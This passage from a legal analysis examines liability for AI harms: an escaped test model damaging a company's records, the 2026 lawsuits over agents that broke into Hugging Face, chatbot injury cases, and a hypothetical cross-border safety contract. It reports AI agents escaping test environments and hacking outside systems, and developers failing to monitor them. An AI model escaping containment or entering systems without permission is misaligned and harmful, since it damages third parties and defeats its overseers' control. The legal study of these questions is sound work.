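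The Directive would not help the Hamburg company, because the company is not a natural person and its records are business data. Neither obstacle would apply to a customer who kept family photographs on the company's servers. But a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and this model was still in testing. The customer could argue that the model went into service in the EU when it began operating on a German server. The developer would reply that an escape does not count as use, and would probably win.

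Both claimants must therefore rely on national tort law, and they first need a court that can hear their claims. The EU's rules on jurisdiction mostly concern defendants based in the EU, so a German court would apply German rules, which let it hear a claim if the harm took effect in Germany. The company could instead sue in California, where the developer is based, but California courts can decline a case that would be better heard elsewhere.

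OpenAI has recently argued for opposite forums in two Canadian disputes. In one, Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario for copyright infringement. An Ontario court can presume jurisdiction if, for instance, the defendant does business in the province or committed the wrong there. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in the United States, but Ontario's Court of Appeal disagreed, according to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026).

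The other dispute concerns a February shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account the previous June without telling the police. Victims and their families sued in California, and in September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss their claims, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. According to Kauno diena's *Dėl šaudynių Kanados mokykloje padavė į teismą „OpenAI“*, OpenAI argued this time that the claims belonged in Canada, where damages would probably be much lower.

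The province filed its own suit in California days later. In November it argued that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, was in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The Hamburg company might also choose California for the evidence, because American courts give claimants much wider access to a defendant's documents than German courts do.

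The court must then decide which country's law applies. EU courts follow the Rome II Regulation, which normally applies the law of the country where the direct damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences follow. German law would therefore apply if the records were on servers in Hamburg. If the servers were in Ireland, the developer could argue that Irish law applies because the direct damage occurred there and only the financial effects occurred in Hamburg. The court can also take account of the safety rules in force where the test took place. A California court would instead compare the interests of the two places and might choose either law.

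To prove negligence, the company must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care. A useful English precedent is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which young offenders escaped from an island camp and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that their guards could owe the owner a duty of care because such damage was foreseeable. Since the break-ins of 2026, damage by an escaped model has been foreseeable too.

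Carelessness is harder for an outsider to show. The company would want to know whether the developer had monitored the test and whether monitoring would have stopped the model in time. If the intrusion took 20 minutes and a reasonable monitoring system would have raised the alarm after an hour, the lack of an alarm made no difference.

The claim can also fail because of the type of loss. The table shows the likely legal position if the developer was careless. French law, included for comparison, would apply if the damage had occurred in France.

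| Loss | EU Directive | German tort law | French tort law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's corrupted records | No | Probably, as damage to property | Yes |
| Orders lost while it restores them | No | Probably, as a result of that damage | Yes |
| Orders lost because it shuts down undamaged systems to check them | No | Usually not | Yes, if the shutdown was a direct result |
| A customer's private photographs | Only if the model was on the market | Probably | Yes |

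English judges draw the same line between property damage and purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), careless contractors cut the power to a foundry. The foundry recovered £368 for a spoiled batch of metal and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches. In 2019, California's supreme court likewise denied compensation for purely financial losses to businesses that lost customers during a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The rule protects defendants from unlimited claims, but it can exclude the larger loss, since an intruder that copies files and damages nothing may cost its victim more than one that deletes a few.

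Anti-hacking statutes may offer another way to sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which involved roughly 700 agents. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law and the state's ban on unfair business practices, and that Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. It is uncertain whether a company "knowingly" enters a computer, as the anti-hacking law requires, when its model does so against the company's wishes.

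LASST also has to show a loss of its own. It says it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. In 2023 California's supreme court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association that had responded to an insurer's policy. If a court accepts LASST's loss, AI safety groups could seek orders against unsafe testing even when the victim prefers not to sue. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

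A state has more power to find out the facts before it sues. In its own suit over the break-in, California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than the company had made public. NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cautions that this figure does not mean 80 attacks on outside organisations.

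### Safety standards as evidence of carelessness

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States because courts use them to decide what a reasonable developer would do. Their main example is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, which suggests that developers devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a generative AI system that poses unacceptable risk. The companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 also named NIST's framework as a possible forum for shared standards. Kierans and colleagues conclude that many developers without such a plan already seem to be breaching their duty of care.

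They also cite a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs missed the weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Most other tug owners did not supply receivers either, but the court still found these owners at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

The paper is right about evidence but overstates the case for a breach. NIST tells companies to use its framework as best suits their needs, and a jury could decide that a developer had managed the risk in another way. A missing plan also creates no liability unless it caused someone's loss. The tug owners were held liable because a radio would have warned them of the storm, but a plan to halt dangerous systems can't prevent harm if nobody notices that a model has escaped.

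A developer's own warnings can be stronger evidence than a general standard. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face break-in that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A claimant could use this to show that OpenAI knew of a feasible precaution. However, lawyers may respond by telling companies not to put such warnings in writing. Under the Directive, a court presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence. This discourages companies from hiding documents, but does little to stop them from avoiding written records.

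### Parent companies

A developer might run risky tests through a subsidiary with few assets. Company law normally treats parent and subsidiary as separate, so the parent is not liable for the subsidiary's debts. In England, however, a parent can owe its own duty of care to people harmed by the subsidiary's work.

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued a London company over pollution from a copper mine that its subsidiary ran. They relied partly on the parent's published environmental standards and its statements about overseeing the mine. The UK Supreme Court let the case continue, holding that a parent's duty depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the relevant work. A parent that publicly claimed to exercise such control might owe a duty even if it did not exercise it.

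In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 people brought claims against Shell's parent company over oil spills in Nigeria. Lower courts had stopped the claims, but the Supreme Court allowed them to proceed because internal documents might show how much control the parent had over its Nigerian subsidiary's operations.

If a London developer published one safety policy for its whole group and its subsidiary in Singapore ignored it during a test, a victim could use the policy to sue the parent in England. But in both rulings the court decided only that the claims were arguable, and Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability. The law may also encourage a parent to stay out of its subsidiary's safety decisions. Since Brexit, English courts can more easily send cases against English companies to foreign courts, though in 2024 the Court of Appeal let workers from a Malaysian factory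 sue Dyson in England.

### The injury cases of 2026

Most claims against AI developers so far concern harm to chatbot users. In January, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle five American cases, including one brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after forming a close attachment to a chatbot. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026) found no public settlement terms. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* says the companies admitted no liability in at least two of the cases.

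Garcia's case settled before any appeal of a May 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product-liability claims. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* describes the ruling as a rejection of the defence that a chatbot is a service, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. These readings are closer than they sound, because the judge allowed claims about design features, such as the lack of an age check, but did not decide that everything a chatbot writes is a product.

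OpenAI faces the largest group of claims. In February a San Francisco court brought twelve of them together, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service in those proceedings. On 13 April a federal judge in the same city allowed a related suit to continue. It concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI objected because the mother's estate was already suing in state court, but the judge thought that whether ChatGPT caused her death might be a different question from whether it caused his.

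Causation is likely to be the hardest issue in all these cases. OpenAI has blamed one teenager's death on his misuse of ChatGPT. In October it told a Florida court that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information the chatbot supplied (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Blaming the user is a stronger argument when the chatbot supplied facts that anyone could find in a library than when it encouraged the user for weeks. The argument would be weaker still for an agent that got out of its test environment, because the developer would have no user to blame.

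The most useful precedent for claimants comes from social media litigation. In March a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman harmed by the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube, and on 9 June the judge upheld the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge separated liability for design from liability for content, from which federal law and the right to free speech often protect companies. Meta expects to win on appeal.

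Foreign families are also suing in California's courts. In October, the parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI there. They want damages and limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

### Weil's case for more liability

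Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks tort law should be the main way to govern frontier AI. *Your AI Breaks It?*, his article in the magazine Noema, compares developing such systems to keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite, activities that already carry strict liability. If AI developers were strictly liable too, the Hamburg company would not have to show that the developer had monitored its test badly.

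Even under strict liability, a developer cannot pay for harm that exceeds what it is worth. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, an AI system that killed a million people would cause a loss of $13 trillion, about twelve times Anthropic's value at its offer price in November. A developer bankrupted by a disaster would pay no more if the disaster were ten times worse.

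Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages, extra money on top of compensation, in cases where the harm was small enough to pay for but could have been catastrophic. In its simplest form the extra sum would be

M = r × K / q,

where q is the chance of an accident the developer can pay for, r the chance that the same conduct causes a catastrophe, and K the loss in that catastrophe. Suppose a test has a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 million of damage and a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10 trillion. Ordinary damages give the developer an expected bill of $1 million (ignoring what it could pay after a catastrophe). The catastrophe adds $10 million of expected harm, so M is $1 billion. With it, the expected bill rises to $11 million, the full expected harm.

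The result depends heavily on r, which nobody can measure. If the jury thought the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000, M would be $10 billion. American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. In this example they are exactly ten times the compensation. Weil accepts that the law would have to change.

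Developers might also respond by preventing only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. In the comments on his LessWrong post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger and proposed making punitive damages depend on how closely the small harm is tied to the catastrophic risk. A developer would pay high punitive damages for letting an agent escape, because the measures that prevent small escapes also make large ones less likely, but little for an error in a tax calculation. Weil also conceded that liability is unlikely to deter a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller accidents.

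Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung also support liability, but mainly as a "gap-filler" until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on people who have not agreed to them.

### Ball's case for certification

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, proposes replacing part of tort law with private oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for harm caused by other people misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke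 the licence of a private body it found careless, and every developer that body had certified would then lose protection. This should discourage developers from choosing the most lenient auditor.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company because the fraudster used its lines, and intelligence has even more possible uses than a telephone. Ball argues that if a developer had to pay for every foreseeable misuse, it would be paying for almost anything people do. Claimants would also sue the richest defendant rather than the most blameworthy one. When a Chinese start-up released Manus, an agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, Ball thought Anthropic would be the easiest target if the agent did harm.

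Critics also raise practical complaints. By Ball's figures, victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under the federal vaccine injury scheme. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so they set no precedent. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, objects that judges and juries without expertise set the standard of care after the injury, perhaps ten years after the developer made its choices.

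Strict liability would answer part of that objection, because a jury would no longer have to decide what precautions were reasonable years earlier. The jury would still have to decide what caused the harm and, under Weil's scheme, how likely a catastrophe had been. Ball's comparison of AI to the telephone is also weaker than it looks, because an AI model can write a fraudster's script, which a telephone line can't, and its developer can train it to refuse some requests.

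The two men disagree less about escaped models. Ball writes that a developer could and probably should face liability if a model got out of a test and began defrauding people, and the protection he proposes would not cover such a case. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he grants that supporters of liability "have a point". The dispute is therefore mainly about misuse by customers. If a criminal used a model to harm a hospital, Ball's plan would let the hospital sue only the criminal, whom it might never find.

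A US state legislature could adopt the plan, but EU governments could not apply it to claims under the Directive. The Directive forbids national limits on liability and keeps the manufacturer liable when a third party contributes to the harm. An American developer with a certificate would still have to pay a patient injured in France.

### Insurance and developers that cannot pay

Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil combined strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have to show before release that it could pay for at least some of the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian working group that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, because a developer that owes nothing for an accident has little to insure.

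Insurers, however, are moving to limit cover for AI. Some asked in 2025 to exclude AI losses, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding injuries and damage arising from generative AI from general business policies. Specialist cover exists, but a small developer without it may have only its computers and code to pay a claim with.

Ball points out that uncertain liability caused a similar shortage in the 1980s, when vaccine makers and day care providers struggled to find insurance. If insurers refused to cover frontier models, Weil's requirement would amount to a ban on releasing them. People who think the models are too dangerous to insure might welcome a ban, but governments that want the technology probably would not. When the United States faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957, it limited the industry's liability. Kierans and colleagues suggest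 a similar cap for AI developers that earn a safety certificate. Victims would be more certain of receiving some compensation, but the cap would not reduce the harm above it, which someone other than the developer would have to bear.

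## A safety agreement between American, European and Chinese developers: a worked example

The contract in this section is hypothetical, as are its three parties: Aspen, a Delaware corporation; Bouleau, a French company; and Liushu, a company in Hangzhou. Each promises the other two not to release a model above a stated level of capability until an outside laboratory has tested it. Each promise is consideration for the others. Because the parties are competitors agreeing on a condition for release, we assume they have already obtained any antitrust clearance they need.

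### What triggers the test

The contract uses computing power as a first filter, because testing every small model would waste the laboratory's time. Scholefield and colleagues list the thresholds in existing laws and proposals: the EU AI Act uses 10^25 training operations, President Biden's executive order used 10^26, and treaty proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25. The three developers choose 10^25. They also cover any smaller model trained on the output of a covered one, because this training can pass on much of the larger model's ability.

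The laboratory then gives each covered model a screening test. Suppose the stated capability is breaking into a standard simulated company network, unaided, in at least half of all attempts. According to the researcher Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The laboratory can therefore quickly clear the models that fail. For each model that passes, it has 30 days to find out whether the developer's safeguards stop outsiders from using the ability. If the safeguards fall short of an agreed score, the developer improves them and the laboratory tests again.

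When the model reaches the score, the laboratory issues a notice of completion. A tribunal can then decide most disputes by checking whether the developer released a covered model without a notice. The parties should not call the notice a safety certificate, because the UK AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot show with confidence that a system is safe.

"Release" means giving customers access, publishing the weights or licensing the model to anyone else. It does not include the developer's own experiments, so this contract would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Preventing an incident like that would take a separate promise about containment.

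### Inspection without exporting secrets

The laboratory tests each model on the developer's computers, and its staff may not take the weights away. It sends a separate team to each developer so no team can pass one company's plans to another.

Chinese law complicates even this. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A private tribunal is arguably neither, but a cautious lawyer would ask for approval first. The State Secrets Law, which China tightened in 2024, bans sending secrets abroad without permission, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret, which could easily include a report on how well Liushu's model attacks computer networks.

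The laboratory therefore has a branch in each country, with local staff who follow the same procedure. The Chinese branch sends out only the scores and the notice. This may satisfy the law, but it leaves Aspen and Bouleau relying on people whom the Chinese authorities could pressure, and Liushu would have the same worry about the American branch.

The laboratory can partly check its branches by having its Singapore office retest the public version of each model. If that version breaks into the network twice as often as the Chinese branch reported, the other parties have evidence to take to a tribunal. The retest happens after the model's release, but a developer that expects it has less reason to manipulate the first test.

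### Who can bring a claim

A charity signs the contract as a fourth party. The three developers then cannot cancel the promise without the charity's agreement, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI could cancel theirs between themselves. The charity can also bring a claim when none of the developers wants to.

The charity could instead have been a third-party beneficiary, but then Liushu could argue that it had never agreed to arbitrate with the charity. Chinese courts take that objection seriously. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards in China Between 2012-2022* found 14 cases in which a Chinese court had completely refused to enforce a foreign award. Nine of those refusals were because there was no valid arbitration agreement, for instance because the signatory had no authority or a party had signed a different version of the contract. Everyone should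 therefore sign the same final text, and Liushu should provide proof of its signatory's authority.

### Governing law and seat

The parties choose English law and arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation in Paris. English law is a familiar neutral choice. The ICC received 881 arbitration cases in 2025, and English law governed the contract in 113 of them, as many as the laws of all American states combined (ICC 2026). Choosing Delaware law might make it easier to get an order to perform, but Liushu would be unlikely to accept the law of a rival's home state.

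The seat is the place whose courts supervise the arbitration and can set the award aside. Each option has a drawback.

- **Mainland China.** Chinese courts can enforce a domestic award directly, whereas they must first recognise a foreign one, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains. But only courts can grant interim measures there, according to Aceris Law, so the tribunal could not order Liushu to hold back a release while it heard the case. A new Arbitration Law, in force since March 2026, does let the courts order a party to do or refrain from something, even before the arbitration starts (Morrison Foerster's *China’s 2025 Arbitration Law Comes into Effect*).
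- **Hong Kong.** Since 2019, parties to arbitrations that approved institutions run in Hong Kong have been able to ask mainland courts for interim measures. This would be the best seat for stopping Liushu quickly. However, the United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so Aspen might need a licence to send the tribunal technical evidence.
- **Singapore.** Its courts can enforce the orders of emergency arbitrators, and both Chinese and American companies use it often. But mainland courts generally do not grant interim measures to support an arbitration there.

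The three developers choose Singapore, mainly because Aspen would refuse the other two options. Acting against Liushu will be somewhat slower as a result, and they try to make up for this with money.

### Money held as security

Each developer gives a Singapore bank a sum that it loses if a tribunal finds that it released an untested model. To deter a breach by a developer that cares only about money, the sum S must satisfy

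S > G / p,

where G is the gain from the breach and p the probability that someone catches the developer and makes it pay.

Suppose an early release is worth $200 million. The other parties have an 80 per cent chance of discovering that the model needed a test, and a 90 per cent chance of then winning, so p is 72 per cent. The security must exceed $278 million. If the winner instead had to pursue the loser's assets abroad, with a 60 per cent chance of collecting, p would fall to 43 per cent and the sum needed would rise to $463 million. A smaller sum is therefore enough if the money is taken in advance.

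Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of p, which may be optimistic. The parties settle on $400 million, which deters a developer as long as it estimates its chance of having to pay at more than 50 per cent. No developer needs to lock up cash, because a bank can guarantee the payment for an annual fee of 1 per cent, or $4 million per developer.

A larger sum would deter more but would be harder to defend under the English penalty rule. The minimum would also have to grow with the value of releasing first. If that value were $2 billion, the minimum at the same p would be about $2.8 billion, and fewer developers would sign. Forfeited money goes to a fund for victims of AI accidents, so that neither a rival nor the charity profits from an accusation.

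### Buyers, amendments and exit

If someone buys Liushu's shares, Liushu remains bound, because the contract is with the company. But someone who bought only the model would not be bound, so the contract forbids a developer to sell or license a covered model, or to move it to an affiliate, unless the recipient has signed the contract and provided its own security. The contract cannot bind the thousands of people who download published weights. A licence could impose conditions on them, but nobody could enforce it against them all.

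All four parties must sign any change to the promise itself. The technical thresholds must change more often, because algorithms keep improving. Scholefield and colleagues discuss some proposals to revise such thresholds once a year and others to revise them every couple of months. In this agreement, an expert panel reviews the thresholds every three months. It can tighten them alone but needs the charity's consent to loosen them.

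A developer may leave with 12 months' notice, but models it began training before it left stay covered, and the bank keeps the security until the laboratory has tested them. The parties will also worry about rivals that never signed, so the panel may shorten the test from 30 days to 10 if an outsider releases a comparable model. The panel may not cancel the test, because then a single reckless outsider could end the contract for everyone.

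### A breach and an emergency arbitrator

Suppose Liushu announces that it will publish the weights of a new model, which it says falls below the threshold. The laboratory's Chinese branch has not screened the model. Aspen's engineers suspect that Liushu trained it on a covered model's output.

Forming a full tribunal takes weeks or months. The ICC can instead appoint an emergency arbitrator, who normally decides within 15 days. The contract should therefore require more than 15 days' notice of any release. A notice period of 30 days would leave time for a court to act on the decision.

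If Liushu gives no notice, the charity might learn on Wednesday of a release planned for Friday. Under ICC's rules of June 2026, an emergency arbitrator can now issue a preliminary order without first telling the other side, but must then promptly hear that side's arguments (ICC, 2026). The new rules also allow such proceedings against a signatory's successor, or against a company that may be bound by the arbitration agreement without having signed it. That would help if Liushu moved the model to a sister company the night before the release.

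Emergency arbitrators refuse most requests. Of the 25 orders in ICC's figures for 2025, 15 dismissed the request, six granted it in full and four granted it in part. Those disputes were mostly commercial, and an arbitrator often refuses when money could repair the loss later. The charity would have a better argument than most claimants, because nobody can take back published weights. But it would also have to show that Liushu's model was probably above the threshold, which is difficult before anyone has tested it. The contract should bar developers from releasing a disputed model until the laboratory has screened it, so that the charity would have to prove only that no screening had taken place.

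An order is useful only if someone can enforce it in time. French judges can order urgent measures before a tribunal exists, and American courts often do the same, so the charity has a fair chance of stopping Bouleau or Aspen. Its order against Liushu comes from an arbitrator in Singapore, and mainland Chinese courts have no clear duty to enforce it. Liushu might still obey because of its $400 million, or because the full tribunal would hold disobedience against it.

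### Enforcing the award

Suppose Liushu ignores the order and publishes the weights. The tribunal later awards the security to the victims' fund and orders Liushu to remove its own copy of the weights and release no update until the laboratory has tested it. The Singapore bank pays as soon as it receives the award. The charity has to go to a Chinese court to enforce the rest of the award.

It relies on the New York Convention of 1958, which the United States, China, Britain, Singapore and every EU country have joined. The winner gives the court the award and the arbitration agreement, and the court must enforce the award unless one of a few exceptions applies. The loser can resist by proving that

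- the arbitration agreement was invalid or a party lacked the capacity to make it,
- the loser had no proper notice or could not present its case,
- the award decided matters outside the agreement,
- the parties had agreed on a different tribunal or procedure, or
- the award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has set it aside.

The court can also refuse on its own initiative if its law does not allow arbitration of the subject or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy. A guide for judges from ICCA, an international council of arbitration specialists, describes the list of grounds for refusal as exhaustive. A tribunal's mistake about the facts or the law is not on the list, so Liushu could not reopen the question of whether it needed a test.

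Public policy is the exception that a government would be most likely to influence, but courts have read it narrowly. In 1974 an American appeals court enforced an award against a construction company that had abandoned a paper mill in Egypt during the 1967 war. The company argued that American public policy had required it to leave because the two countries had broken off relations, but the court refused to treat the foreign policy of the day as public policy. However, in *Eco Swiss v Benetton* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's core competition rules do count as public policy, so a French court could refuse an award that enforced an illegal agreement between competitors. This is another reason to obtain clearance before signing.

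### How often courts in China and the United States enforce awards

Chinese courts enforce most foreign awards. The study on Kluwer Arbitration Blog covered 203 applications between 2012 and 2022. Of the 193 with a classifiable outcome, courts fully enforced 91 per cent, partly enforced 2 per cent and refused 7 per cent. Only one refusal rested on public policy, because the award conflicted with an earlier Chinese judgment. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reports that courts enforced 69 of 75 foreign awards in 2023. A lower court that wants to refuse enforcement needs the approval of the Supreme People's Court, and courts referred only two foreign awards for approval in 2024, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's 2024 Judicial Review of Arbitration Annual Report* (2025). This requirement makes it harder for a local company to get help from a friendly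 judge.

These figures are encouraging for a party claiming money. But in 202 of the 203 applications the winner wanted to seize property, so the figures are almost no evidence of whether a Chinese court would order a company to take down a model. Most of the cases came from ordinary trade rather than industries that the government considers strategic, and two bodies that specialise in shipping and cotton disputes accounted for many of the London awards.

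American courts also enforce most awards. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?* examined 960 petitions filed in federal courts between 2011 and 2019. When the loser fought the petition, courts accepted an objection to the award itself in 5.7 per cent of cases. Including procedural defects, the failure rate was 14.6 per cent, and for awards made outside the United States it was 26.9 per cent. One likely reason is that the court had no jurisdiction over a foreign loser. Each developer should therefore agree in the contract that American courts may enforce an award against it, so that Aspen or the charity could pursue any assets Liushu has in the United States.

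American courts have enforced Chinese arbitral awards in recent cases. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the enforcement of a Chengdu award of more than $52 million, rejecting the argument that a distracted arbitrator had made it contrary to public policy (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Affirms $52M Chinese Award For Investment Dispute* (2025)). The same court has upheld the confirmation of a Beijing award of about $30 million, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Confirmation of $30M Arbitral Award*.

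### Why the contract avoids national courts

The parties could have chosen a court in London instead of a tribunal in Singapore. Two newer Hague conventions were meant to make court judgments as easy to enforce abroad as arbitral awards. The 2005 convention covers judgments from a court that the parties chose as the only place to sue. According to HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025), the 2019 convention also covers many judgments where the parties made no such choice.

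| | New York Convention 1958 (awards) | Hague 2005 (chosen courts) | Hague 2019 (other judgments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bound | Signed in 2009, not ratified | Signed in 2022, not ratified |
| EU | All members bound | Bound | Bound since September 2023, except Denmark |
| United Kingdom | Bound | Bound | Bound since July 2025 |
| China | Bound | Signed in 2017, not ratified | Not signed |

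Information on the 2019 convention's status comes from HCCH, which administers both treaties. The two conventions would make a London judgment easy to enforce against Bouleau, but they would not help against Aspen or Liushu. Neither covers temporary injunctions, and the law firm Stephens Scown notes that the 2019 convention also excludes intellectual property and some competition claims.

China and the United States have no treaty on recognising each other's court judgments, so their courts decide case by case. China Justice Observer's *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments* (2019, updated September 2024) counted twelve American judgments brought to Chinese courts, which recognised six and refused four. American courts had recognised six of ten Chinese judgments and refused two. Chinese courts recognised only 32 foreign judgments from all countries between 2016 and 2025,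 but that was up from two in the previous decade, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global*. They used to require proof that the other country had already enforced a Chinese judgment, but now often accept that the country's law would allow enforcement. In 2025 a Chinese court enforced an American judgment for $73 million, according to ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025).

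Recognition does not guarantee payment. Conflict of Laws' *How many monetary judgments that Chinese courts decided to enforce* examined 29 foreign judgments that Chinese courts had agreed to enforce and could not establish what happened afterwards in 13 of them.

A party that has agreed to arbitrate should also not go to court first. *Silence Is Not Submission* (Yu, 2025) describes a case in which a Californian court gave judgment against a Chinese solar company that had not appeared. A court in Hebei refused to enforce the judgment because the contract contained an arbitration clause and the company had not given up its right to arbitrate by failing to appear.

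### When a government stands in the way

All of this assumes that governments do not interfere with the contract. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, saying the company had helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said this had no factual basis. Since then, anyone sending Zhipu goods, software or technology covered by American export controls has needed a licence, which the department would normally refuse.

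If the department listed Liushu, the contract as a whole would still be legal, and Aspen could still receive Liushu's test results. But the laboratory could not send Liushu an unpublished test containing controlled American technology. Published material is generally outside the controls, so the laboratory could use a public test, but Liushu could then train its model to do well on it. An entity listing does not freeze money, but being put on the Treasury's separate sanctions list can. If that happened to Liushu, the Singapore bank might be afraid to handle its guarantee.

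The controls can also affect an American developer's own models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

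Mayer Brown calls the order's legal basis novel. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. The order relied on a power over remote access that a bill in Congress would give the department. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order set aside. If Aspen had received such an order during a test, it would have had to lock out every foreign member of the laboratory's staff that day.

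If Aspen then stopped co-operating with a listed Liushu to comply with American sanctions, it could be sued in China. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the first successful private claim under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A foreign company had refused to pay a Chinese engineering firm about $12 million after the US Treasury put the firm on its sanctions list. A court in Nanjing froze the foreign company's ship and accepted the case even though the contract provided for arbitration. The foreign company got an American licence, the Chinese firm was paid, and the parties settled before the court had to rule on the arbitration clause. The Supreme People's Court later promoted the case as an example for other courts.

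### Illegality and force majeure

English law gives a party some protection when a government forbids it to do what it promised. In *Ralli Bros* (1920), a charterer had agreed to pay freight in Barcelona for carrying jute there from Calcutta. Spain then set a legal maximum below the agreed rate. The English court refused to enforce payment above that maximum, because it would have been illegal in the place where it was due. By the same reasoning, Liushu would not have to hand over test data in China if Chinese law forbade it.

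For other obstacles, a contract needs a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events outside its control prevent performance. English courts apply such clauses as written. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), American sanctions hindered a customer's dollar payments, so the customer offered to pay in euros and cover any cost. The UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner could refuse because the contract specified dollars. A safety contract should therefore specify in advance which substitutes for the agreed performance are acceptable. If an export order bars the Singapore office from testing Aspen's model, the American branch tests it instead. If no branch may lawfully test it, Aspen must postpone the release.

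That last sentence is the most valuable in the clause, and the hardest to negotiate. Under an ordinary force majeure clause, a developer that cannot get its model tested is excused from the test, and may argue that it can release the model anyway. Here the developer promises only not to release an untested model, and export controls rarely make it illegal to wait. However, the requirement to wait could let a government delay one company to benefit another. Beijing could block Liushu by refusing permission for the test, though it would have little reason to harm its own developer. It would be more likely to order Liushu to release the model, and a Chinese court would then almost certainly find that enforcing the contract violated public policy.

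### Months for an award, hours for a download

Even when every court co-operates, the law is slow compared with a release.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Users copy published weights | Hours |
| Emergency arbitrator's decision | 15 days |
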